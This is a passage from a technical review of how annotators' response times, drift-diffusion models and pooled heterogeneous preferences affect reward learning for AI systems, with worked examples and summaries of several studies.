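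Suppose the friend's outings differ only in whether they have live music and whether they are outdoors. She answers three questions 20 times each, and in each question the first option has a feature that the second lacks.

| The first option also has | Chose it | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live music | 18 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| An outdoor setting | 15 of 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
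| Both | 19 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The regression gives a weight of 1.1 to live music and 0.6 to being outdoors. These weights predict 1.7 for the last question instead of the observed 1.8, because no pair of weights fits all three ratios exactly. They also predict choices she has never made. For example, she should prefer an indoor concert to a quiet walk by 0.5.

Methods that fit the full drift-diffusion model can use the same data, but Li and colleagues consider them too slow for a system that must choose its next question while the person waits.

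### How many answers does timing save?

Sawarni and colleagues prove a theorem about how precise such estimates become as the data grow. In the simplest case, one person with a threshold of 1 answers the same question $n$ times. The variance of the estimated preference strength is then approximately $V/n$, where

$$V_{\text{choices only}} = \cosh^2(r), \qquad V_{\text{choices and times}} = \frac{r}{\tanh(r)}$$

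For strong preferences, the first expression grows exponentially with $r$ and the second only in proportion to it.

| Preference strength $r$ | Picks the preferred option | $V$, choices only | $V$, choices and times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.38 | 1.31 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 14.2 | 2.07 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 101 | 3.01 | 34 |

To estimate a strength of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, we would need about 127 answers without response times and 108 with them. For a strength of 3, we would need about 10,100 without response times and 300 with them.

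The ratio in the last column equals $\sinh(\ell)/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the log-odds of the choice. This holds for any known threshold, so the saving depends only on how one-sided the choices are. We can use this to guess how many comparisons response times might save when training a language model. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they all had the same tastes and every comparison was equally hard, each would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time. The ratio would then be 1.5, so recording response times would reduce the number of comparisons needed by a third. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and response times would save more on the easy ones.

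Like the earlier estimates, these figures are optimistic, because real decision times also vary for reasons outside the model.

### Choosing which questions to ask

An algorithm that chooses its questions can also cope with one-sided choices by asking mostly about options that are close in value. But Li and colleagues point out that the algorithm doesn't know in advance which options are close, and that people take longer to choose between close options.

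With response times, there is much less reason to look for close comparisons. In the formula above, $r/\tanh(r)$ is simply 1 divided by the mean decision time, so the precision of the estimate depends on the total time the person spends deciding. The 108 slow answers and the 300 fast ones both add up to about 100 units of decision time. Without times, the 127 answers to the close question would take about 117 units and the 10,100 answers to the easy one about 3,400. (Non-decision time still makes many quick questions more expensive than a few slow ones.)

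Li and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a person's favourite option within a fixed number of seconds. They used an existing algorithm called Generalized Successive Elimination, which works as follows:

1. It divides the available time into phases.
2. In each phase, it chooses how often to ask each question so as to reduce the greatest uncertainty about how the remaining options compare.
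3. It asks questions until the time for that phase runs out, then estimates the weights.
4. It keeps the options with the highest estimated values and drops the rest, until one is left.

With 17 snacks, for example, one version kept three after the first phase and one after the second.

The researchers compared three versions. The first used choices and response times, and treated all questions as equally informative when planning what to ask. The second planned the same way but used only choices. The third also used only choices, but favoured questions it expected to be close.

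The first test was a simulation with ten options, five features and 50 questions per run. As the simulated preferences got stronger, the version that used only choices and didn't favour close questions first improved and then got worse. Stronger preferences make the best option stand out more, but they eventually make nearly every answer predictable. Favouring close questions helped when preferences were moderately strong, though in this test the researchers gave the algorithm the true weights so it could find those questions. The version with response times did best, especially for strong preferences. For weak preferences, response times added little but did no harm.

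The next tests started from measured response times in three existing datasets, including Clithero's snack choices and the food choices that Fudenberg and colleagues used.

| Dataset | People | Options per person | Mean non-decision time | Time limits tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles between two foods | 42 | 31 to 95 | 0.75 s | 250 to 5,000 s |
| Clithero's snacks, each against a reference snack | 31 | 17 | 0.37 s | 50 to 300 s |
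| Pairs of snacks | 39 | 21 | 0.64 s | 150 to 500 s |

In all three datasets, the version that used response times found the best option most reliably, and the version that favoured close questions did worst. This time the algorithm had to estimate which questions were close, and slow answers counted against its time limit.

The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's choices and response times, then used it to simulate that person's answers in 300 runs. The algorithm learned from these simulations, not directly from the measured times. The experiments therefore use realistic preferences, thresholds and delays, but the simulated people never get distracted, tired or faster with practice. The results show how much timing would help if the fitted model described each person completely.

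### Learning from pairs seen only once

The ratio method works well when people answer each question several times. But in a large collection of comparisons between language-model outputs, most pairs may appear only once. The ratio for a single answer is $Y/T$, which can be very large when the answer is very quick. With a threshold of 1, these single-answer ratios average 0.89 when the true strength is 0.5, and 3.99 when it is 3.

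Another option is to use each measured time directly and find the reward function that brings $rT$ closest to $Y$. This errs in the other direction, giving 0.30 for a true strength of 0.5. The algorithm needs the *mean* decision time for each pair, and with one answer per pair it has to predict that mean from the answers to other pairs.

Sawarni and colleagues therefore start by training a model that predicts the mean decision time $\hat t$ for any pair. One could then choose the reward function that minimises the plain squared loss

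$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - r\,\hat t\,)^2\big]$$

This estimate is correct if $\hat t$ is correct, but any error in the predicted time causes an error in the estimated reward. For a pair with a true strength of 2, the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean decision time is 0.482. If the predicted time is 20% too low, at 0.386, the estimated strength is 0.964/0.386 = 2.5, or 25% too high. Decision time also depends on reward in a complicated way, so it can be hard to predict even when the reward function is simple.

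Their solution adds a correction based on a rough first estimate of the reward, $r_0$, which can come from the choices alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - (T - \hat t\,)\,r_0 - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2\Big]$$

If the predicted time is too low, the measured times will be longer than predicted on average, and the new term uses that difference to adjust the estimate. The error that remains is

$$\hat r - r = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[T] - \hat t\,)(r - r_0)}{\hat t}$$

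This is the product of two errors, one in the predicted time and one in the rough reward, so it is small when both are small and zero when either is zero. In the example, if the rough estimate is also 20% too low, at 1.6, the final estimate is 2.1. The error falls from 25% to 5%, even though both inputs were off by 20%.

A loss with this property is called Neyman-orthogonal. With such a loss, the rough estimates can improve quite slowly as the amount of data grows. For a linear reward function, it is enough for each of their errors to fall by slightly more than half whenever the amount of data increases sixteenfold. With enough data, the final estimate is then as precise as if the true mean times had been known from the start. The algorithm can fit the rough estimates on one half of the data and the final reward function on the other, so that the two stages don't share the same random errors.

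Sawarni and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee than the one Li and colleagues prove for their ratio method. Li and colleagues' error bound depends on the pair that people decide fastest, so a single very easy comparison weakens it for the whole dataset. In the theorem by Sawarni and colleagues, each pair contributes according to its own mean decision time.

All the experiments used simulated choices and response times. In tests with linear reward functions, the error of the choice-only method grew quickly as preferences became stronger, and the orthogonal loss did better than both the choice-only method and the plain squared loss. It also did better on reward functions generated by random neural networks.

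The most realistic test used real prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images that AI systems generated from written prompts. Sawarni and colleagues treated the scores of an existing reward model, PickScore, as the true rewards and simulated both the choices and the response times from the differences in score. The orthogonal loss again recovered the rewards most accurately and led to better choices on 10,000 new pairs. Because the drift-diffusion model generated the times, this result shows that the method can handle complex inputs, but not that people's response times to images contain the same information.

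### When the threshold is unknown

In practice nobody knows the threshold $a$. If it is the same for all the answers, the algorithm can learn $r/a$ instead of $r$, which gives the same ranking of options. Sawarni and colleagues give a second orthogonal loss for this case, which replaces the rough reward with the predicted mean choice divided by the predicted mean time.

They tested it on simulated data with 2,000 pairs and thresholds from 0.5 to 2.5. The table shows the mean squared error of the learned rewards, then the regret, which is the reward lost by always taking the option that the learned function rates higher.

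| Threshold | Error, choices only | Error, plain loss | Error, orthogonal loss | Regret, choices only | Regret, plain loss | Regret, orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Response times helped more when the threshold was higher, as expected, because cautious people's choices are more one-sided. At a threshold of 2.5, the orthogonal loss halved the error but reduced regret by only 18%. Its regret was also barely lower than the plain loss's.

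A likely reason is that response times are most informative about comparisons with an obvious winner, where the algorithm can already identify the better option. Measuring those preferences more precisely still helps with close comparisons, because the same reward function has to fit both. But anyone who only needs to know which of two answers is better will probably gain less than the variance formulas suggest.

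Learning $r/a$ is a bigger problem when annotators have different thresholds, because the same preference looks twice as strong in someone with half the threshold. Sawarni and colleagues assume that all answers come from one shared reward function and that the features capture any differences between people.

### When the non-decision time is unknown

When Li and colleagues used whole response times instead of assuming a known non-decision time, the algorithm found the best option about as reliably. A constant delay shrinks the gaps between preferences but keeps their order, and finding the best option depends mostly on that order.

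Sawarni and colleagues claim that their method is even safer, because a small error $\epsilon$ in the assumed non-decision time should affect the learned rewards only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$ or so. This doesn't seem to be right. If every decision time is too long by $\epsilon$, a model trained on those times will make predictions that are also too long by $\epsilon$. The difference $T - \hat t$ then still averages zero, so the correction does nothing, and the estimate becomes

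$$\hat r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T] + \epsilon}$$

For small $\epsilon$, the error in the estimated strength is proportional to $\epsilon$. With a threshold of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.3$, a true strength of 3 is estimated as 1.58, the same as with the simple ratio earlier. The orthogonal loss protects against errors in *predicting* the decision times, but not against an error that affects all of them equally.

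Delays that vary between questions are worse, because they can change the order of the estimated preference strengths. For example, suppose a preference of strength 3 is between two long texts that take 1.5 units of time to read, and a preference of strength 1 is between two short texts that take 0.3. If we use whole response times, the ratios are 0.54 and 0.72, so the weaker preference looks stronger.

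Interruptions can do even more damage. Suppose a person with a true preference strength of 2 answers a question 100 times, and one answer takes 60 units of time because the phone rang. In the orthogonal loss, the interrupted answer counts as $1 - (60 - 0.48) \times 2$, or about −118, while the other 99 add up to about 95, so the algorithm would conclude that the person prefers the other option. Sawarni and colleagues limit the influence of any single decision time in their proofs for general reward functions, and a practical system would need a fairly strict limit of this kind.

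### Using only the order of response times

ResponseRank, the method by Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids many of these problems by using only the order of response times within each group of similar comparisons. An answer delayed by a ten-minute break then counts the same as any other slowest answer, and a constant delay makes no difference. The method assumes only that faster answers in the same group tend to reflect stronger preferences.

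Within each group, the algorithm sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial last item with a strength of zero. It then trains the reward function so that the differences in reward between the chosen and rejected options follow this order. For a group of $k$ comparisons with differences $s_1, \dots, s_k$, from fastest to slowest, the probability of the observed ranking is

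$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_k} + 1}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The 1 in the denominator comes from the artificial item. Every comparison has to rank above that item, so the method also learns which option the person preferred. In a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix data with and without response times.

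The friend answered quickly about the hike and slowly about the museum, and the ranking model uses this difference to infer which of the two she prefers. As in the first example, suppose the film is worth 2, and either the hike or the museum is worth 1 and the other 0. Under Bradley-Terry, her choices are equally likely in both cases, so they don't indicate which she prefers. Under the ranking model, the observed order has a probability of 0.49 if the museum is worth more and 0.22 if the hike is. The odds are therefore 2.3 to 1 that she prefers the museum.

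Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method with simulated choices and response times. Each run had 50 training comparisons in five groups, and the annotators in some groups were much slower than those in others. The table shows how often the learned rewards predicted new choices correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

| How the simulated people answer | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with all groups merged | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
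|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Noisy choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

Across these settings, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to perform equally well. The improvement was smallest for the drift-diffusion model, which has the most support from research on people and produced the noisiest response times. The correlation between the true and learned preference strengths rose from 0.50 to 0.56 for that model, and from 0.53 to 0.67 when there was no noise.

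Misleading response times can hurt performance more than good ones help it. In the last two columns, the algorithm did worse when it ignored the differences in speed between groups than when it used no response times. Shuffling the times made it worse still, about nine percentage points worse than Bradley-Terry.

The researchers also tried a method that converts each response time into a preference strength with a fixed formula. When everyone was equally fast and the formula was right, this method was only slightly better at recovering preference strengths than ResponseRank, which ignores the exact times. It was clearly worse when the times came from the drift-diffusion model or when people differed in speed.

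In another set of experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues trained simulated robots and a simulated car without using real or simulated response times. Instead, they ranked comparisons by the difference between the two options' true rewards. The learned reward functions were generally more accurate and the resulting behaviour tended to improve, but each setting had five runs, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

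### Tests with measured response times

The most relevant test for training language models used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. Four people judged each comparison, and the dataset includes their measured response times. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset using several signals of preference strength, then evaluated them on new MultiPref comparisons and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

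| Signal of preference strength | Type | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Measured | Performed poorly |
| "Slight" or "clear" preference, as stated by the annotator | Substitute | +0.6 points, could be chance |
| Agreement among the four annotators | Substitute | +3.0 points |

The researchers took the precautions that earlier work recommends. They compared response times only when they came from the same annotator and were for texts of similar length, and they ranked just two comparisons at a time. They still concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset.

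One possible reason is that the recorded time covers more than the choice. The annotators also rated the strength of their preference, judged the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons, so someone with a clear preference and a lot to say about it could look hesitant. Developers could avoid this problem by recording when the annotator marks the better answer, before asking anything else. Even then, annotators might spend most of the recorded time reading.

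With agreement as the signal, the ranking method matched Bradley-Terry's final RewardBench 2 score using about 30% fewer comparisons, which suggests that the method itself works on language data when the signal is good. But agreement requires several people to judge the same pair, whereas response time takes almost no effort to record.

Some gains in these tests came from something other than information about preferences. On new MultiPref comparisons, even random rankings did better than Bradley-Terry trained for the same length of time, apparently because ranking keeps the reward model from overfitting. This advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2. Any future test of response times should therefore include a version with random times, as this one did.

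Very few other studies, even as of 2026, seem to have tested measured annotator times on language-model outputs. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) extends the theory to models that adapt to a new person from a few examples of that person's choices, without further training. It proves that choices alone are not enough for such a model to adapt correctly to everyone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The proof relies on the same ratio of choices to times, several annotators who share the same preferences, and decision times that follow the drift-diffusion model. The MultiPref result casts doubt on the drift-diffusion assumption, at least for times recorded the way MultiPref recorded them.

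## When does ignoring response time lead to the wrong preferences?

Ignoring response time can lead us to infer the wrong preferences, however much data we collect, if people are more careful with some comparisons than others or if a dataset pools people who want different things. If the data come from one person who is equally careful with every comparison, ignoring response time only means we need more comparisons.

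Ignoring response time does no harm for that person, because a Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ learns $2ar$ instead of $r$. If the person's threshold $a$ is 2 and their preference strengths are 0.5 and 1, the model learns 2 and 4. Both numbers are four times too large, but they are in the right order and proportion, and they predict the person's future choices correctly.

### When people take more care over some comparisons

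Suppose an annotator compares answer A with answer B in the morning, when she has plenty of time, and answer A with answer C in the evening, just before she goes home. She slightly prefers A to B ($r = 0.5$) and clearly prefers A to C ($r = 1$), so she prefers B to C. But her threshold is 2 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening.

| | A or B, unhurried | A or C, in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| True preference strength $r$ | 0.5 | 1 |
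| Threshold $a$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chooses A | 88% | 73% |
| Strength inferred from choices, assuming $a = 1$ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean decision time | 3.05 | 0.23 |
| Mean choice divided by mean time, $r/a$ | 0.25 | 2 |
| Strength inferred from choices and times | 0.5 | 1 |

An algorithm that uses only her choices and assumes a constant threshold infers that B is further below A than C is, so it ranks C above B. More answers would not correct this ranking, because the choice rates would stay near 88% and 73%. With the decision times, we can recover the true strengths as before, by multiplying $ar$ (1 and 0.5, from the choices) by $r/a$ and taking the square root.

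Recording times isn't enough if the algorithm assumes a single threshold. Suppose she had compared A with B in a hurry and A with C at leisure. She would then choose A over B 62% of the time and A over C 98% of the time, so her choices would correctly rank B above C. But the ratio of mean choice to mean time would be 1 for A against B and 0.5 for A against C, and a method that ranks options by this ratio alone would put C above B. The algorithm has to estimate a threshold for each condition, which requires both choices and times from that condition.

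Better data collection can also prevent the mistake. If the annotator had answered both questions equally often in each condition, she would have chosen A over B 75% of the time and A over C 86% of the time. These rates give the right order, though the strengths inferred from choices alone are still out of proportion (0.55 and 0.89). Asking her to compare B with C directly would also help, but most pairs of answers in a large dataset are never compared.

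Randomising the order of questions doesn't help when the questions change how careful people are. For example, annotators may think harder about medical advice than about jokes. A reward model trained on both would then learn exaggerated preferences about medical advice, relative to those about jokes.

### When annotators want different things

Now suppose many annotators each choose once between a chatty answer and a concise one. They all have a threshold of 1. Most slightly prefer the chatty answer, but a minority strongly prefer the concise one. A positive preference strength means the annotator prefers the chatty answer.

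| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Preference strength | 0.5 | −2 | −0.25 on average |
| Choose the chatty answer | 73% | 2% | 51.7% |
| Mean decision time | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

On average, the annotators prefer the concise answer, but the chatty one wins the vote. A Bradley-Terry model that accounts for the threshold infers a strength of 0.03 in favour of the chatty answer. Again, more data can't correct this, because a population in which everybody had a strength of 0.03 would produce the same 51.7%, and anonymous choices about this pair can't distinguish that population from this one.

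The ratio of mean choice to mean time also gets the sign wrong, at 0.04. If we average the equation from the gambling argument over all annotators, we get

$$a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[rT]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

which is an average of their preferences, weighted by how long they take. People with weak preferences take longer, so they count for more.

People who choose the concise answer take 0.65 units on average, compared with 0.92 for those who choose the chatty one. This gap suggests that preferences vary across people, because the drift-diffusion model predicts no difference for a single person or a population with identical preferences. About 69% of the very fastest choices are for the concise answer.

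Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two options, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count rather than by majority rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users a little but hurts poorer students a lot.

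*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Borda count can also favour an option that nobody cares much about. Its example has three equally common types of reader.

| Value of a summary | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
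| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so it has the highest Borda count.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers include. In another example, three answers have average values of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the worst answer makes up 2% of the answers that annotators see, the best one ranks first. At 4%, the answer worth 4.5 ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

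Disagreement doesn't always cause such errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by average value if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about the other content. They also prove that no algorithm that receives only anonymous comparisons can rank options by average value in every population.

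They also tested what happens when the pooled judgements follow different criteria. In an existing dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then gave them pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, the one trained on helpfulness 52.4%, and the one trained on everything 25.1%. The experiment used real human judgements, but the conflict was between the annotators' instructions, and the researchers didn't use response times.

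Developers could reduce the problem by recording who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues show that even two comparisons from the same annotator allow an approximate correction. They also consider full correction in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. If every type of annotator has judged every pair, such a method can find the best policy given enough data, but it must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a reward model for each type instead.

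### Recovering the average from anonymous answers

Echenique and colleagues recover the average preference without knowing who gave which answer. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its decision time, then average the results. For this to work, the weight $w(T)$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\,w(T) \mid r\,] = r \quad \text{for every } r$$

If an annotator's weighted choice is right on average for any preference they might have, then the average over all annotators is right for any mix of preferences.

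For a given preference strength, choice and time are independent, so the left-hand side is the mean choice multiplied by the mean weight. The mean weight must therefore equal $a/\mathbb{E}[T]$. The obvious candidate, $a/T$, is too large on average, like the single-answer ratios earlier. Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth function has the right average. It is a ratio of two infinite series, but for quick answers it is very close to

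$$w(t) \approx \frac{a}{t} - \frac{1}{a}$$

and for slow answers it approaches zero. The table gives the weights for a threshold of 1.

| Decision time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the choice | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

In the example with the chatty and concise answers, the fastest choices mostly favour the concise answer and have the largest weights, so the weighted average is −0.25, the correct value. Individual weighted choices vary a lot, so even if we knew the threshold, we would need roughly 300 annotators to get an estimate two standard errors below zero. With choices alone, no number of annotators would be enough.

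To estimate an unknown threshold, the method calculates the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all answers, written $\hat L(\lambda)$, where a large $\lambda$ makes slow answers count for almost nothing. The estimated threshold is

$$\hat a = \frac{\log \hat L(\lambda) - \log \hat L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

For the same group of annotators, with $\lambda = 8$ and unlimited data, this estimate is 0.97, close to the true value of 1. The simpler estimate that uses only $\hat L(\lambda)$ is 0.73. Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimated threshold and average preference both converge to their true values if $\lambda$ grows slowly enough as the data increase.

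The result extends to many pairs of options in a model where each annotator has their own feature weights. A linear regression of the weighted choices on the differences in features between the two options then recovers the population's average feature weights. This requires that the questions people receive are unrelated to their tastes. If people who like jokes mostly compared jokes, the regression could not recover the average for the whole population.

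A more demanding assumption is that all annotators share the same threshold. If they don't, the estimated threshold converges to the lowest one in the group, so a few hasty people can determine it for everybody. For example, if the method used a threshold of 0.5 for the annotators above, whose true threshold is 1, the estimated average preference would shrink from −0.25 to about −0.05. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as the users of one labelling interface. That doesn't help with differences within a group, and individual thresholds can't be estimated when each person answers only once.

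Non-decision time also distorts the estimated threshold. In the example, a constant delay of 0.1 units would raise it from 0.97 to 1.57, and the error would grow as more data allowed a larger $\lambda$. A version of the formula with three values of $\lambda$ removes the effect of a constant delay, but the researchers leave randomly varying delays to future work. For long texts, they suggest adding a feature that represents how hard the answers are to read and compare. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because a feature in this model changes the drift rate and therefore which answer people prefer.

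In simulations with shared thresholds and varied preferences, the method's error kept falling as the data grew from 1,000 to 10 million answers. The error of a Bradley-Terry model levelled off, even though the researchers gave it the true threshold.

The test with measured response times was less decisive. It used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. Echenique and colleagues drew samples of up to 5,000 choices, hid who had made them, and estimated how much people cared about money relative to delay. For the largest samples, the estimate with response times was within 4 degrees of the target direction, while the estimate from choices alone was 6 to 7 degrees away. (The measure of agreement was 0.998 compared with about 0.994, where 1 is perfect.)

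Both estimates were therefore close. The researchers computed the target by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the results, which gives cautious people more weight if thresholds differ. The experiment shows that response times help to reproduce what we would have learned from knowing who made each choice, but it can't show that either estimate matches how strongly people feel on average. The researchers also didn't correct the response times for non-decision time.

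### Adapting to a new person

An alternative to averaging is to adapt to each new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones.

The theory covers a simplified transformer that multiplies each earlier choice by the difference in features between the options, averages the results, and applies a fixed matrix $U$ learned in training. The paper proves that for some populations, this procedure mispredicts some people even with unlimited training data and unlimited examples from the new person.

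The proof uses options that differ in a single feature, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. If a person values the feature at $\theta$, the average in the first step is $\tanh(\theta/2)$, and a correct prediction requires

$$U \tanh(\theta/2) = \theta$$

No single number $U$ satisfies this for everyone. If the average choices in the training population are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, as in the proof, the best value of $U$ is about 2.6. For a person with $\theta = 1$, the transformer then predicts a 77% chance of choosing the preferred option, when the true chance is 73%. For a person with $\theta = 4$, it predicts 92%, when the true chance is 98%.

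The proof of this result doesn't support the paper's strong conclusion that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers. In the proof's own example, we could recover $\theta$ exactly from the choices alone by inverting the $\tanh$ function. The error comes from using a fixed linear rule to interpret the choices.

Response times make the relationship linear. The mean choice divided by the mean response time is proportional to $\theta$, so one fixed matrix works for everyone, including people unlike anyone in the training data. The paper proves that the prediction error then approaches zero, but this requires many annotators with the same preferences to answer each question.

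The paper's experiments compare accuracy for people like those in the training data with accuracy for people unlike them. The tests on simulated people used the simplified transformer and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified transformer, familiar preferences | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Simplified transformer, new preferences | 78.3% | 89.1% |
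| GPT-2, familiar preferences | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2, new preferences | 69.4% | 87.5% |

Using response times made predictions much better for new preferences but worse for familiar ones. A fixed rule trained on choices can be nearly right for the people it was trained on, and estimates based on response times are noisier.

The other dataset, which Li and colleagues also used, contains measured response times from 42 people choosing between gambles over foods. After 16 examples, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 67.5% to 71.0% for familiar people and from 63.1% to 70.5% for new people. With only four examples, the gains were less than 3 points. These gains are encouraging because the times came from real people, and because they appeared even though the researchers had to treat small groups of participants as if they shared the same preferences, which they almost certainly didn't.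 But the versions with and without response times also learned from different targets, so some of the gain may come from the change in training method. A version with shuffled times would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Is average preference the right target?

Even a perfect estimate of the average preference is useful only if we want the average. Averaging counts strong preferences more heavily, which helps the students who need the Pell Grant but also gives more influence to anyone with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

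Shirali and colleagues defend the average by showing that other rules can give inconsistent answers. Suppose one type of person values option X at 4 and option Y at 2, while another values X at 1 and Y at 2. A rule that maximises the value for the worst-off type selects Y. But comparisons reveal only differences in value, so the data fit equally well if the second type values X at 6 and Y at 7. The same rule then selects X. X has the higher average in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's values avoid this problem, and they argue that unequal weights need a strong justification.

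This argument holds only if everyone's values are in the same units. If we tripled the second type's original values, to 3 for X and 6 for Y, the average would favour Y. The Bradley-Terry model does not allow this change, because it assumes that everyone chooses equally reliably for a given difference in value. If some people choose more reliably than others for the same difference, the average depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

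Response times don't remove this difficulty, because we can't tell from them whether one person's thinking is noisier than another's. Suppose the minority who strongly prefer the concise answer are half as noisy as everyone else. Their measured strength of −2 would correspond to −1 on the majority's scale, and the average would be 0.05 in favour of the *chatty* answer.

Echenique and colleagues argue that response times make it possible to compare one person's utility with another's, because response times measure how intense a preference is. This matters for Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no voting rule can meet certain basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. They cite 1977 work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that traces this result to the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people. If some comparison is possible, adding up utilities can become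 a reasonable rule.

That reply explains why comparability would be valuable, but not why drift rates are comparable across people when some people's thinking may be noisier than others'. The weighted average is still well defined as the average drift rate, but choosing to maximise it partly means choosing whose preferences should count for more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid relying on the average alone by using a reward model that estimates a range of possible values for each answer. Developers can then choose answers whose value is acceptable even near the bottom of the range. On the prompts designed to cause harm, one version of this method reduced how often the model preferred the harmful response from 25.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method doesn't need response times, but it still has to place different people's judgements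 on one scale to identify those near the bottom.

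## What is lost when learning from demonstrations ignores timing?

A method that ignores the timing of a demonstration loses evidence about how the person planned, which it needs to distinguish what they wanted from what they failed to think of. Suppose the friend is visiting a seaside town with two beaches, one at the end of the main street and the other two bus rides away. She goes to the near one. She may prefer it, or she may not have worked out how to reach the other. If she studied the bus map for ten minutes before setting off, the second explanation is less likely.

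Most methods use only the route a person takes, not how long she spends planning it. As we saw earlier, planning time can help identify a goal, and leaving out response times can reverse a ranking learned from comparisons. With demonstrations, the learner also has to infer both the person's preferences and her planning ability from the same actions. The main studies of this problem show how much the inferred preferences depend on a good model of planning, but they did not test how much timing would help us build one.

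### Any goal can explain any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns $R$ into behaviour. We observe the behaviour $p(R)$ and want to know $R$.

Every reward function fits every behaviour if we are free to choose the planner. We can prove this by imagining, for any reward function, a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives. For example, a friend might love the far beach but have a planner that always sends her to the near one. More demonstrations don't help, because we can imagine a planner that produces those too. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell described is milder, since watching a perfect planner in enough different environments would largely resolve it.

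An obvious reply is that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The friend wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and always takes the most rewarding action available.
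- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always takes the least rewarding one.

Each program needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation must also reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that it is probably longer because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

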